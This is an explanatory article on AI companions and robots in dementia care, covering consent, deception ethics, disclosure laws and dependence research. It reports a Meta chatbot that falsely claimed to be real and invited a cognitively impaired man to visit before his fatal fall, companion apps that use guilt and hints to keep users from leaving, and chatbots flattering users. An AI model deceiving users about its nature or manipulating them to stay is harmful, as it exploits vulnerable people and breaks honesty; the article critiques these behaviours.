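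The organiser's worry also deserves an answer, because a daughter who lives 200 miles away and can't reach her mother by phone has a real problem. Some relatives are themselves uneasy about monitoring. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a son who had put a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable watching her change her clothes. An only child interviewed for *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* compared constant monitoring to a boarding school, though another saw little need for privacy between relatives.

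A narrow agreement can often address the worry. The robot might alert the daughter if her mother reports a fall or feels ill, but not pass on conversations or daily mood scores. The mother should know when it has sent a message. The daughter can promise to raise any concern with her mother before discussing it with a doctor or a care home, except in an emergency. If they can't agree and the mother has capacity, her decision about her own information is final. The daughter may stop paying but should not threaten to stop visiting.

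Even if the mother lacks capacity, the organiser should not monitor her secretly for convenience. *Toward better technology for social health in dementia*, a review of published recommendations, includes one against monitoring people with dementia without their consent. Taken literally, that would rule out a door sensor for a man who walks into traffic at night and can no longer consent. A substitute decision-maker can reasonably accept the sensor because the danger is specific and the information limited, but access to everything he tells an AI companion is much harder to justify.

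### When refusing for someone does harm

Relatives who dislike robots can also impose their own preferences. Berridge lists missing out on helpful tools as one result of families having to work this out alone. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, a participant wanted a robot to remember their tasks, and saw that it could tell someone where to look for them after a fall. One supporter in the Let's Talk Tech pilot was pleased to learn that her husband would be quite comfortable with a location tracker. If she had refused it on his behalf to protect his dignity, she would have been wrong about what he wanted.

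This is a sound argument against automatic refusal, but its strength depends on what the person would lose. Companions appear to reduce loneliness only modestly on average, so if a family declines one and arranges regular visits, she has probably lost little. Refusing a fall alarm to someone who falls often is more serious. The argument is weakest when someone uses it to justify surveillance, because she can often have a companion that doesn't report on her. If she might enjoy one and nobody knows her earlier views, the family will learn more from a two-week trial without recording or sharing than from a debate. If the product can't work that way, a robotic pet without a microphone connection or camera may be a better place to start.

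### From mild impairment to loss of capacity: an example

Joan, an invented 83-year-old widow in Leeds, has mild Alzheimer's disease. Her daughter Ruth lives two hours away and wants to get Joan a talking robot with separate settings for memory, camera and alerts. Joan has named Ruth as her attorney for money and welfare.

**Mild impairment.** A friend explains the robot at Joan's kitchen table. Joan can explain back what it does, who would hear from it and what it costs, so she makes all five decisions. She accepts the robot and lets it remember her stories. She refuses the camera, and allows an alert to Ruth only if she says she has fallen or feels ill. Ruth had hoped for daily mood reports but won't receive them. They choose a monthly contract, write down Joan's wishes and give a copy to her son.

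Fourteen months later, Joan still knows that the robot talks, that she likes it in the evenings and that she can tell it to be quiet, so she can decide to keep it. But on two good mornings, after several simple explanations, she insists that nobody could hear her through it because "it's only a wireless", and she can't compare the price with her pension. Ruth therefore takes over decisions about money and about what the robot records, remembers and shares. She pays by the month and keeps the settings Joan chose. When Joan starts missing lunch, Ruth is tempted to turn on conversation summaries. She leaves them off because Joan refused them in writing, and a carer who calls at noon can see whether Joan has eaten and make her lunch.

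A year after that, Joan can no longer make any of the five decisions. She smiles when the robot speaks and sometimes answers, which is a reason to keep it in the room. She doesn't know that it stores anything, and its record of her stories no longer helps her follow the conversation, so Ruth turns the memory off. Joan also can't be relied on to say when she is ill, so Ruth no longer counts on the alert to protect her and arranges a second daily visit.

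**Dissent.** That winter, Joan starts covering the robot with a tea towel and whispering when she is on the phone. The carer checks for pain, a hearing problem and a change in the volume, and finds none of these. Ruth switches the robot off for a week, then tries it once more, quietly, one afternoon. Joan tells the carer to "get that man out of here". Ruth sends the robot back, asks the company to delete the recordings and stored memories, and moves her evening call to the hour when Joan used to talk to it.

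## Telling the user what the system is

By the end of the example above, Joan seems to have taken her robot for a man, though nobody had lied to her. The robot spoke in a human voice and asked how she was, and nobody explained what it was once she could no longer follow an explanation. People call all of this deception, as they do when a machine claims to be human. Families need to distinguish these cases because only the maker can fix some of them, while others depend on what relatives and carers say.

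### What people mean by deception

The clearest case of deception is software telling a user that it is a person, a lie no user needs to enjoy the conversation. A maker can forbid this, as ElliQ's does in the fixed rules accompanying its published code of ethics.

A lifelike design alone can cause the same mistake. Paro has fur and cries like a seal pup, and a good synthetic voice sounds much like a person on the telephone. Simulated feeling causes a different mistake. A user can know that she is talking to a machine and still believe that it missed her. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robots that coach older adults, notes that some users may fear their robot will forget them while they are away from home.

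Relatives and carers can also deceive by silence. For example, when a woman with dementia asks whether her robotic cat has had its supper, her daughter might not tell her that the cat is not alive.

Users can also be wrong about whether a person is involved. The same review describes people who think a doctor reads what they type to a medical chatbot, and people who don't know that a human is guiding the device. In the Tokyo trial, operators wrote many of the robot's replies. Someone who confided in such a robot because they thought it was only a machine would have unknowingly confided in a stranger. An honest explanation therefore covers both what the device is and who can hear or read the conversation.

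### The objection to machines that seem to care

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, argue against robot companions in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They accept that some people will grow attached to robots, feel loved by them and be happier, and that happiness is better than sadness, all else being equal. But they argue that robots can't feel affection, so anyone who feels cared for by one must have a false belief about it, whether consciously or as an automatic reaction.

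They object to this for two reasons. People have a duty to see the world as it is, although failing to do so is, in their view, only a minor fault. More seriously, most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. The Sparrows borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine offers a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse it, because they want their lives to go well and not just to feel that way. So a deluded person may be happier without being any better off. Anyone who sets out to create the delusion treats an older person as an object to manage, even if the aim is to make them happy. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) restates the point as a contrast between happiness and the objective elements of welfare.

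The argument depends on the claim that robots help only by deluding people. In a footnote, Sparrow and Sparrow allow that someone with no illusions might enjoy a robot, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window, which is pleasant and does little lasting good. They also wrote that no robot of the time could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. That is out of date, since some people have talked to an ElliQ for years. A robot that reminds a man to take his pills is also useful to him whether or not he believes it has feelings.

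The objection is harder to assess when it treats automatic reactions as delusions. If responding warmly to something lifelike is a delusion, then so is crying at a film, and hardly anyone thinks a cinema wrongs its audience by showing one. If only conscious beliefs count, many users are not deluded. The objection is most convincing for people who sincerely believe that the machine loves them.

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who work in computer science and robotics, instead judge whether someone has been deceived by whether that person has a false belief, whatever the maker intended. Deception in nature can also be unintended, as when a butterfly that tastes good escapes birds by resembling one that doesn't. On this view, a robot deceives anyone who comes to think it understands or cares about them. The Sharkeys consider deception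 wrong when it harms individuals or society, but not in every case.

The Sharkeys describe two kinds of harm. First, people who think a robot cares about them may neglect their friends, worry about the robot, or confide things that a company then uses to sell to them. Their relatives may also visit less, believing that the robot meets the need for company. Second, people may overestimate what a robot understands and, for example, follow its advice or leave it in charge of a frail person. The Sharkeys would put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as with medicines, and prohibit robots in sensitive uses such as care unless there was convincing evidence of benefit.

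Sharkey and Sharkey report that the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count something as deception only if someone intends to create a false belief, so Paro doesn't qualify. Sorell and Draper consider deception wrong when the deceiver is manipulating someone for their own ends. But intent can be a matter of degree. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, treats deception as a spectrum, from features with effects that nobody foresaw to features that a designer knows will mislead.

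These views lead to different verdicts on the same case. Suppose a woman in late dementia believes that her robotic cat is alive, is calmer as a result, and has as many visitors as before. The Sparrows would say she is happier but not better off. The Sharkeys would see a deception, but perhaps a harmless one. Sorell and Draper would probably see no deception by the maker. The Sharkeys' approach is the most useful for a family because it focuses on things relatives can check, such as whether visits have become less frequent.

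### Make-believe, dolls and comfort

One reply to the objection is that many users know they are pretending. Sharkey and Sharkey cite the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who compares such technology to a magic show that the magician and the audience perform together. A widower who says goodnight to his robot may be doing much the same as someone who talks to a photograph. This is a good defence of lifelike design and simulated feeling when users know what the device is, but it doesn't justify a device falsely claiming to be human, because people can't join in a pretence they don't know about.

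The make-believe reply fails when the user can't keep in mind that the cat is a machine. Pretending means treating it as a cat while knowing that it isn't one, so a person who has forgotten this is no longer pretending, even if she agreed to the game a year ago. The Sharkeys concede a similar point about older people with cognitive limitations.

Another reply is that robots are no worse than dolls and pets. Some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls, which can prompt memories and conversation. The Sharkeys cite reports that many of these people come to believe the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own beds so it can sleep well. If giving people these dolls is acceptable, the argument goes, giving them a robotic cat should be too.

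This comparison still works when the user is confused, but it shows only that the problem is not unique to robots. Anyone who condemns the robotic cat should also worry about the doll, and either could still be harmful. The comparison also covers only silent or simple devices. Unlike a doll, a chatbot can ask for money, pass on a secret or invite someone to visit, and a confused person may act on what it says.

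The comparison with real pets is weaker because a dog has needs of its own and can be pleased to see its owner, even if people imagine that it understands more than it does. The Sparrows think that such independent demands are part of what makes a relationship rewarding. A robot can imitate these demands, but it has no needs.

The remaining consideration is comfort. A person with late dementia may be frightened for much of the day, and something that reliably calms her has great value. The Sparrows' claim that people want real love and not an illusion is also less persuasive for someone who may no longer be able to compare the two. Many care staff think similarly. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care professionals often went along with residents who took a robotic pet for a real one. They saw its realism as an advantage and cared more about residents' wellbeing than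 about the deception.

Relatives may be similarly pragmatic. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* surveyed 67 younger adults, and 20 raised an ethical concern, most often about deception or reduced human contact. Several set the concern aside if the robot soothed their relative or made things easier for the family. But staff and relatives benefit when a resident is calm, so their approval is weaker evidence than the resident's own reactions.

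Some professionals remain uneasy, including a doctor interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* who felt that using robots somehow deceived people. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* argues that even if robots became lifelike enough to deceive people with dementia, doing so would hardly be justified, because more help from human carers is a better alternative. This is a strong argument against buying robots to cut staff, but it is weaker when the real alternative may be a sedative, as it may be at three in the morning in a home with two carers on duty.

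The appeal to comfort is the only one of these replies that doesn't depend on what the user understands or on a comparison with something else. But it justifies a device only while the device comforts the user. AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’* quotes the researcher Wei Qi Koh on robotic pets that people thought were dead when the batteries ran out. Comfort also can't justify a machine's false claim to be human, since a machine that doesn't make that claim can comfort a person just as well.

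### What older people want

The Sparrows propose asking whether older people would choose robots if they were fully informed and had real alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers. They suggest giving a representative group time and access to experts on both sides, then holding a vote. The survey by Berridge and colleagues is a rough substitute, since it included no debate and showed people only pictures of two robots.

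That survey asked 825 American adults how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main supporter "letting you believe that an artificial companion is a real human". As reported earlier, 69% would be uncomfortable. The full answers show how strongly people felt:

| Answer | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 36% | 49% | 44% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28% | 24% | 26% |
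| Somewhat comfortable | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Very comfortable | 12% | 7% | 9% |

Women were less comfortable with the idea than men, and people who were confident with computers were more comfortable with it. People with memory problems did not clearly differ from the rest. One respondent called the intimacy of such companions an illusion and "dishonest - and creepy". But 16 people wrote that if they had dementia, they would not have an opinion or would not care.

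The question was about a carer staying silent when someone mistakes a machine for a human. It didn't cover robotic pets or simulated feeling, so the result is no reason to take away a robotic cat. The respondents also didn't have dementia, and several found it hard to predict how they would feel. Still, their answers are a good reason not to assume that a person would want the illusion. Nearly a third would accept it, so the only way to know a person's preference is to ask early and record the answer with their other wishes.

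People also object to a machine that imitates a relative. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, participants discussed giving the robot Pepper the voice of a loved one. "That would deceive me, I don't want that," one older person said. Family and professional caregivers had similar doubts, which apply equally to griefbots that speak as the dead.

In a 2026 study from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a chatbot that talks aloud through a cartoon of a friendly Singaporean woman. The researchers then asked whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. Practical matters such as ease of use, together with health, explained 26% of the variation in their answers. How human, genuine and close the conversation felt explained another 27%. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being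 genuine rather than ‘human’* reports that people who saw the chatbot as more human were less willing to use it, once the researchers accounted for how close the interaction felt.

Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves out that last condition. Among people who felt equally close to the chatbot, those who found it more human were less willing to use it. But seeming human may also make people feel closer to a chatbot, and closeness made them more willing to use it. The two effects could cancel out, so the published result doesn't show that a less human chatbot would attract more users overall. Participants also all tried the same chatbot, in a single session, rather than choosing between chatbots as the headline suggests.

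An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern among 32 people who used Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. It adds only a little support because it was small and tested the same product. Rüth and Eifler (2026) found the opposite in an experiment. Potential users gave slightly higher ratings to chatbots that looked more human, but Rüth and Eifler concluded that other things matter more than appearance.

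These results suggest that a maker has little to lose by being honest about what a companion is. The Singapore participants were more willing to use a chatbot that felt genuine and responsive, and a chatbot can be both while telling people that it is a machine. The results don't show how human a companion should look or sound.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old Thai man living in New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and declined mentally afterwards, and Facebook became his main social outlet, according to Longreads. On Facebook Messenger he had romantic conversations with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot based on a character the company had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly assured him it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address.

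One evening he packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train. His wife, Linda, followed his location through an AirTag tracker. It travelled about two miles, stopped by a university car park, and then appeared outside a hospital emergency room. He had fallen and was not breathing when the ambulance arrived, according to an extract from the Reuters investigation in FlowingData's *chasing a fictitious chatbot* (2025). The AI Incident Database (2025) dates the fall to 25 March 2025 and his death to 28 March.

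Wongbandue was married, he could have fallen on any evening walk, and the chatbot was a general product, not one designed or sold for the care of older people. His death is therefore weak evidence of how risky a robot like ElliQ is for a widow. The public accounts also all come from one Reuters investigation, though the agency's reporting on Meta won a Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

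But he was out that night because he believed a woman was waiting for him. The false statement matters more here than the flirting, since he would have had no reason to pack a bag for someone he knew was a program. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* reports that his daughter Julie told Reuters she could understand a company trying to hold a user's attention, but that "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane". His family were close by and worried about him, so having relatives around is not enough protection. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* mentions a disclaimer, but this written warning evidently did not outweigh a companion that kept telling him the opposite.

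### Disclosure law in California, New York and the EU

The three main disclosure laws all took effect after Wongbandue's death. The table sets out what they require for an adult user.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Senate Bill 243 | General Business Law, Article 47 | AI Act, Article 50 |
| In effect since | January 2026 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
| When the user must get a notice | If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human | At the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough | By the first interaction, unless the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
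| Reminders | None for adults | Every three hours of continued use | None specified |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | National authorities can impose fines |

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts basic smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. It requires reminders every three hours, but only for users the company knows are children.

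New York's law applies to systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. ElliQ appears to fit that description. Paro, a robotic seal, probably falls outside both state laws, because they deal with machines that people might mistake for humans.

The EU rule is broader as written, since it requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Under the preamble to the AI Act, companies should consider users who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. A separate article bans AI that exploits such vulnerabilities in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A later section covers China's measures on humanlike AI.

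These rules are useful against a company that hides what its product is, but they do much less for someone with memory loss. The tests in California and the EU depend on what a reasonable or observant person would realise, so a company could argue that its cartoon robot is obviously a machine and needs no notice, even if a particular user is sure that it is her nephew. None of the three disclosure duties expressly forbids a companion from contradicting its notice later in the conversation, although a court might decide that a contradicted notice was never clear.

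A notice at login also has practical problems. A daughter may log in once, when she sets up the device, and a robot that is always on has no login after that. Small print doesn't help someone who can't read it. Even a user who reads and understands the notice may forget it within ten minutes, while still talking to the companion. New York's reminders every three hours are better than nothing, but a person with dementia may never talk long enough to get one.

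Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that a robot's constant reminders that it is a machine would stop people from becoming attached to it, and they think the reminders might spoil the comfort it gives. For someone who forgets what they have been told, a companion that is recognisably a machine in every exchange will probably work better than a separate warning. It can have a plainly mechanical body, use a name like "your robot", and never claim to have a home, a family or a childhood.

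### What to say to the user

The wording below is a suggestion that no study has tested. When the person first uses the device, someone they trust should explain it with the device in front of them both: "This is a machine that talks. It isn't a person, and it has no feelings, even when it sounds fond of you. The company keeps a record of what you tell it." If people write or check the replies, the explanation should include that. For someone who can't follow that much, two sentences are enough: "This is a talking machine. You can turn it off here." The family should then keep calling it "the robot" or "it", because calling it "she" contradicts the explanation.

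A direct question always deserves a true answer, from the device as well as from people. The question "Are you real?" can mean several things, and the answer should fit what the person wants to know:

| What the person wants to know | Wording for the device |
|---|---|
| Whether it is human | "No, I'm a computer program. I'm not a person." |
| Whether they can meet | "No. I'm a program, so there is nowhere to visit. Would you like to phone your daughter?" |
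| Whether it loves them | "I'm a machine, so I can't love anyone. I'm here to talk whenever you like." |
| Whether anyone else can hear | "The company keeps a record of what we say." (Adjust this to the product.) |

Most families can't write a companion's replies, but they can test them. Before the older person starts using the companion, the organiser should ask it these questions in several ways, including at the end of a long, affectionate conversation, because a language model may answer differently each time. A companion that ever claims to be human or suggests meeting in person is unsuitable for anyone whose memory is failing.

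Repeated confusion is harder to handle, and dementia carers have long disagreed about how to respond. Reality orientation means reminding people of the facts, while validation means responding to the feeling behind what they say without insisting on the facts. The hardest cases are about death, as when a widow asks where her husband is. Learning that a cat is a toy is usually much less painful, so there is less reason to hide the truth about a device, though correcting someone ten times a day can still humiliate her.

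A reasonable middle course is for carers to answer truthfully if the user asks what the system is, leave a harmless mistake alone if she doesn't, and invent nothing. If she is stroking a robotic cat, the carer can say, "It's lovely and soft. Did you have a cat at home?" If she asks whether it is real, the carer can say, "It's a toy cat that moves. You can keep it on your lap." If the battery has died and she is crying, the carer can say, "It has only stopped for a minute, and I'll get it going again." That is true and kind. The carer doesn't need to make up a trip to the vet, which the user may then worry about all afternoon.

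Carers should be more cautious with a talking device. If the user hears it and thinks a stranger is in the house, the carer can point to it and say, "That voice is the machine. There's nobody here but us." If the user is still frightened, the carer should stop explaining, switch the device off and put it out of sight.

An explanation is also not enough once a false belief about the system affects what the user does, such as waiting up for a robot, turning visitors away because of it, or trying to send it money. The family should then remove the device, or at least the function that causes the trouble. A man with memory loss who is packing a bag to visit a chatbot may agree that it is only a program but soon forget. Someone needs to stay with him that evening and take the chatbot off his phone.

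## Watching for dependence and other harm during use

Some harm from a companion is sudden, as when someone leaves the house at night because of a false belief. Dependence develops more slowly. A dependent person cannot easily cut back, and their use cuts into their sleep, money, care or time with other people. A family may notice only after a widow has stopped going to her card game. Participants in the main studies were about 40 years old on average, so the studies are better evidence of what to look for in an 80-year-old than of how likely dependence is.

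### How dependence can form

An AI companion is available at any hour and can listen to the same story repeatedly, while a friend or relative may be asleep, busy or irritable. A 2020 article in Generations, the journal of the American Society on Aging, explained that ElliQ users place the robot where they spend most of their time, so talking to it takes less effort than finding the phone. Choosing the robot over a phone call on one evening is harmless, but if a user regularly does so over a year, the friends who no longer get calls may stop calling too.

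Companions also tend to agree with their users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) links this to training on people's preferences, which rewards chatbots for flattering users and repeating their beliefs. If a widow complains that her daughter is selfish, a friend might ask what the daughter said, while a chatbot may simply sympathise, which makes it more pleasant to talk to but prolongs the quarrel.

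Some devices start the conversation. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*, a New York Times feature (Saslow, 2026), describes how ElliQ does this. Software estimates how likely the person is to respond, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the score is high, the robot speaks. If it is slightly lower, the robot may shift on the table, pulse its light or show something on its screen. The software then ranks a few dozen goals, such as drinking enough water or staying in touch with people, and picks one to pursue.

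The robot also picks a memory to go with the goal. In an example from Skuler, the head of Intuition Robotics, it asks how the user slept and mentions the stomach ache that kept her awake earlier in the week, when she was worried about a friend. Skuler told the trade publication The Robot Report that the robot brings up memories to motivate the user to act on a goal. But a companion that remembers her friend's name and her bad night is harder to give up, because she would have to tell everything again to anyone new.

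Skuler told investors that the company had analysed more than 100 relationships between users and their ElliQ robots. A few users treated the robot as a casual acquaintance, but most confided in it as a close friend, a therapist or even a life partner. Although this is the company's own analysis and Skuler presented it as good news, it shows that strong attachment is common enough for a family to expect it.

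### Heavy use and harmful use

Saslow's article is about Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow who lives alone on the Washington coast. At first she turned down jokes and games from ElliQ, her companion robot. Later, when a storm cut the power and the robot slumped forward, she worried more about it than about wind or flooding, and said that seeing it so lifeless "broke my heart".

Worrell was attached to the robot, but nothing in the article suggests harmful dependence. She still drove to yoga every week, had begun to stay afterwards to talk with six other women, and stopped to greet her neighbours on the way home, so she had a lot to tell the robot.

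Hours of use can be a misleading measure of harm. A man who has his robot play audiobooks for four hours every afternoon may lose nothing by it, while a woman who talks to hers for only 40 minutes, but at three in the morning, may be too tired to go out the next day. Every morning, ElliQ greets Anthony Niemiec, the widower whom Quiroz-Gutierrez profiled, and asks how he slept. He sends it away when he has had enough, which is a sign that he controls the use.

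A family can test for dependence by asking the person to go without the companion for a weekend, with something else planned. Missing it is normal, but it is more worrying if they can't last the weekend or hide that they used it. If they go back to calling friends and sleeping well during the break, the companion was probably displacing both, although one good weekend may be a coincidence.

Some people have the opposite problem and find a companion oppressive. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found it rude, invasive or patronising for a robot to speak first, or felt that this threatened their independence. A robot is harming someone who has stopped sitting in her own living room to avoid it, even though she isn't dependent on it.

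### Two studies of ChatGPT users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The 981 people who finished had an average age of 39.9.

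By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone had a chatbot, so the season or time itself could explain both changes. The people who used ChatGPT longest each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence (distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and on problematic use. Of these four outcomes, emotional dependence was most strongly linked to daily use.

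This doesn't prove that longer use caused the harm, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone who fell ill or quarrelled with a partner in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and also become lonelier. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, with the heaviest user averaging 28. After a week, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people showed very little.

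Some of the details can help in choosing settings. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The advantage faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Among heavy users overall, impersonal conversations were linked to more dependence than conversations on topics users chose themselves. A widower who asks a chatbot about every small decision may therefore need watching as much as one who tells it about his marriage.

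An automated check also classified 14% of the expressive voice's messages as ignoring the user's discomfort or need for space, compared with 3% of text messages. Fang and colleagues suggest that voice systems may interrupt people. Older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and few participants could have been near 80.

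In the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), software classified more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection or seeking support, without anyone reading them. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. The two papers are not independent, because the same eleven people wrote both. Four of them work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

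Even among heavy users, most people rarely or never showed most of these signs. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use stayed level or declined for most heavy users, but it grew for a minority. In the 28-day trial, too, the rise in dependence and the fall in socialising were clearest among the people who used ChatGPT most.

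Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for the trial (39%) completed it. Those who left may have been bored or may have found the chatbot upsetting, and the results don't show which. The analysis of ordinary users doesn't have this drop-out problem, but it can't show whether the chatbot changed anyone.

An agency with 100 companions in people's homes should look beyond the average, which may hardly change if ten users have stopped seeing their friends and the other 90 are fine. Staff with little time should start with the ten people who use the device most and find out how each is living.

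### Companions that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly with each of six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers sorted the replies. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something interesting still to come, or implied that the companion would suffer. Others described the companion grabbing the user's arm.

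| App | Replies that tried to manipulate the user into staying |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Adding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. Flourish also shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressing them to stay.

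An experiment then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. After talking for 15 minutes with a companion that the researchers had built, 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42 said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. Those who were told that the companion wanted to say one more thing before they went stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. A plea that the companion existed only for the user kept people for 42 seconds.

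People stayed out of curiosity after the hint, and partly out of anger after the more forceful messages, rather than out of enjoyment. Many were also being polite. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 43% answered courteously, and three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. An older person brought up never to hang up on anyone might find it at least as hard to leave, but the study did not test this.

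In a second experiment, with 1,160 people who were also 42 on average, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In a third, 1,137 people with an average age of 46 read and rated one of the replies. Those who read the hint recognised it as manipulative but were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral goodbye. Families therefore can't rely on users to complain about the most effective tactic.

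These experiments measured a delay of a minute or two in a single session, which is a long way from dependence. None of them focused on older people, and De Freitas and colleagues did not test ElliQ. A family can check its own companion by starting several conversations and ending each one with a different goodbye. If the companion resists in a share *p* of its replies, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* goodbyes is:

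chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At Chai's rate of 13.5%, 10 goodbyes would reveal the problem about 77% of the time, and 20 would reveal it nearly 95% of the time. These figures assume that each reply is independent of the others. The test is worth repeating every few months because updates can change the replies.

### ElliQ's code and its interaction counts

Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, addresses overuse in the code of ethics on its *Building responsible AI* page, last updated in May 2026. Under the heading "Human connection first", the company commits to strengthening relationships between people, not replacing them. To avoid over-reliance, ElliQ is supposed to encourage contact with others and limit how often it approaches the user each day. The code doesn't give a number for that limit.

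The company and its public partners also present frequent use as a success:

| Where the figure comes from | Interactions per day | One every (16 waking hours) |
|---|---|---|
| New York's aging office, in Fortune | 33.6 | 29 minutes |
| Skuler on the New York and Washington pilots, in Saslow | 41 | 23 minutes |
| The company's website, Intuition Robotics | More than 55 | 17 minutes |
| Washington pilot, in Fierce Healthcare | 60 | 16 minutes |

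The website compares ElliQ's figure with 6.3 a day for ChatGPT and 2.8 for Amazon's Alexa. It also advertises that 97% of users remain after 30 days and that the average relationship lasts more than 600 days. ElliQ's figures would look just as good if many of its users had become dependent.

Berlinger and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the Hastings Center for Bioethics in the United States, analysed the code principle by principle in a preprint dated August 2026. They read it alongside an article by Skuler and an internal document about ElliQ's character. They interpret the principle on human connection to mean that it is ethically unsound to use metrics and marketing that favour interaction with an AI over interaction with people. They recommend that companion robots limit the time users spend with them, and cite both ChatGPT studies on the risk of overdependence.

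Skuler and Gili Ilan, the two authors who work for Intuition Robotics, also drafted or contributed to the documents the paper analyses. The paper discloses this, and a foundation grant to the three Hastings Center authors supported the work. The paper is a useful guide to what the company intends, but a study of documents can't show whether the robot keeps to its limit in people's homes.

The code and the counts could be consistent, because the code limits the robot's own approaches to users, while the counts may consist mostly of conversations that users start. Saslow writes that Worrell's robot spoke unprompted every few hours, and Broadbent and colleagues mention prompts several times a day. At that rate, the robot's approaches would account for only a small part of 60 interactions, unless the company counts each reply in a conversation separately. The website's label, "voice interactions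 initiated per user", doesn't make clear who started them.

However, limiting the robot's approaches does little to prevent overuse if users start most of the interactions. Sixty 30-second exchanges a day would take half an hour, longer than the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial spent with ChatGPT each day. The purpose of the interactions is also unclear. Participants in the Washington pilot averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, less than one a day in total. One activity may include many exchanges, but that would still leave many of the 60 daily exchanges unexplained.

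The count of conversations is a reasonable check that people are using the robot, and a low count would be a bad sign, because a robot nobody talks to can't help anyone. But the count doesn't measure benefit. By its own principle, the company should publish how often users see or phone other people before they get an ElliQ and six months later. Until it does, an agency should ask for that figure, for the daily limit on how often the robot approaches a user, and for separate counts of the conversations the robot starts and those the user starts.

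### Money and persuasion

Many companion apps earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues found that five of the six apps they tested sold premium extras and three carried advertising. ElliQ's code prohibits using the relationship to sell more products or services, which is an advantage over such apps if the company keeps to it.

A promise not to upsell doesn't remove every commercial interest. According to Fierce Healthcare, ElliQ can prompt users to complete health questionnaires and help insurers improve their results on CAHPS and HEDIS, two sets of measures for comparing American health plans. Skuler said the company had to show what ElliQ does for "a health plan or a payer" as well as for older adults. A reminder about an overdue test may benefit both the user and the insurer. But the code includes a promise of companionship free from commercial interests, so users should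 know when ElliQ asks a friendly question on their insurer's behalf.

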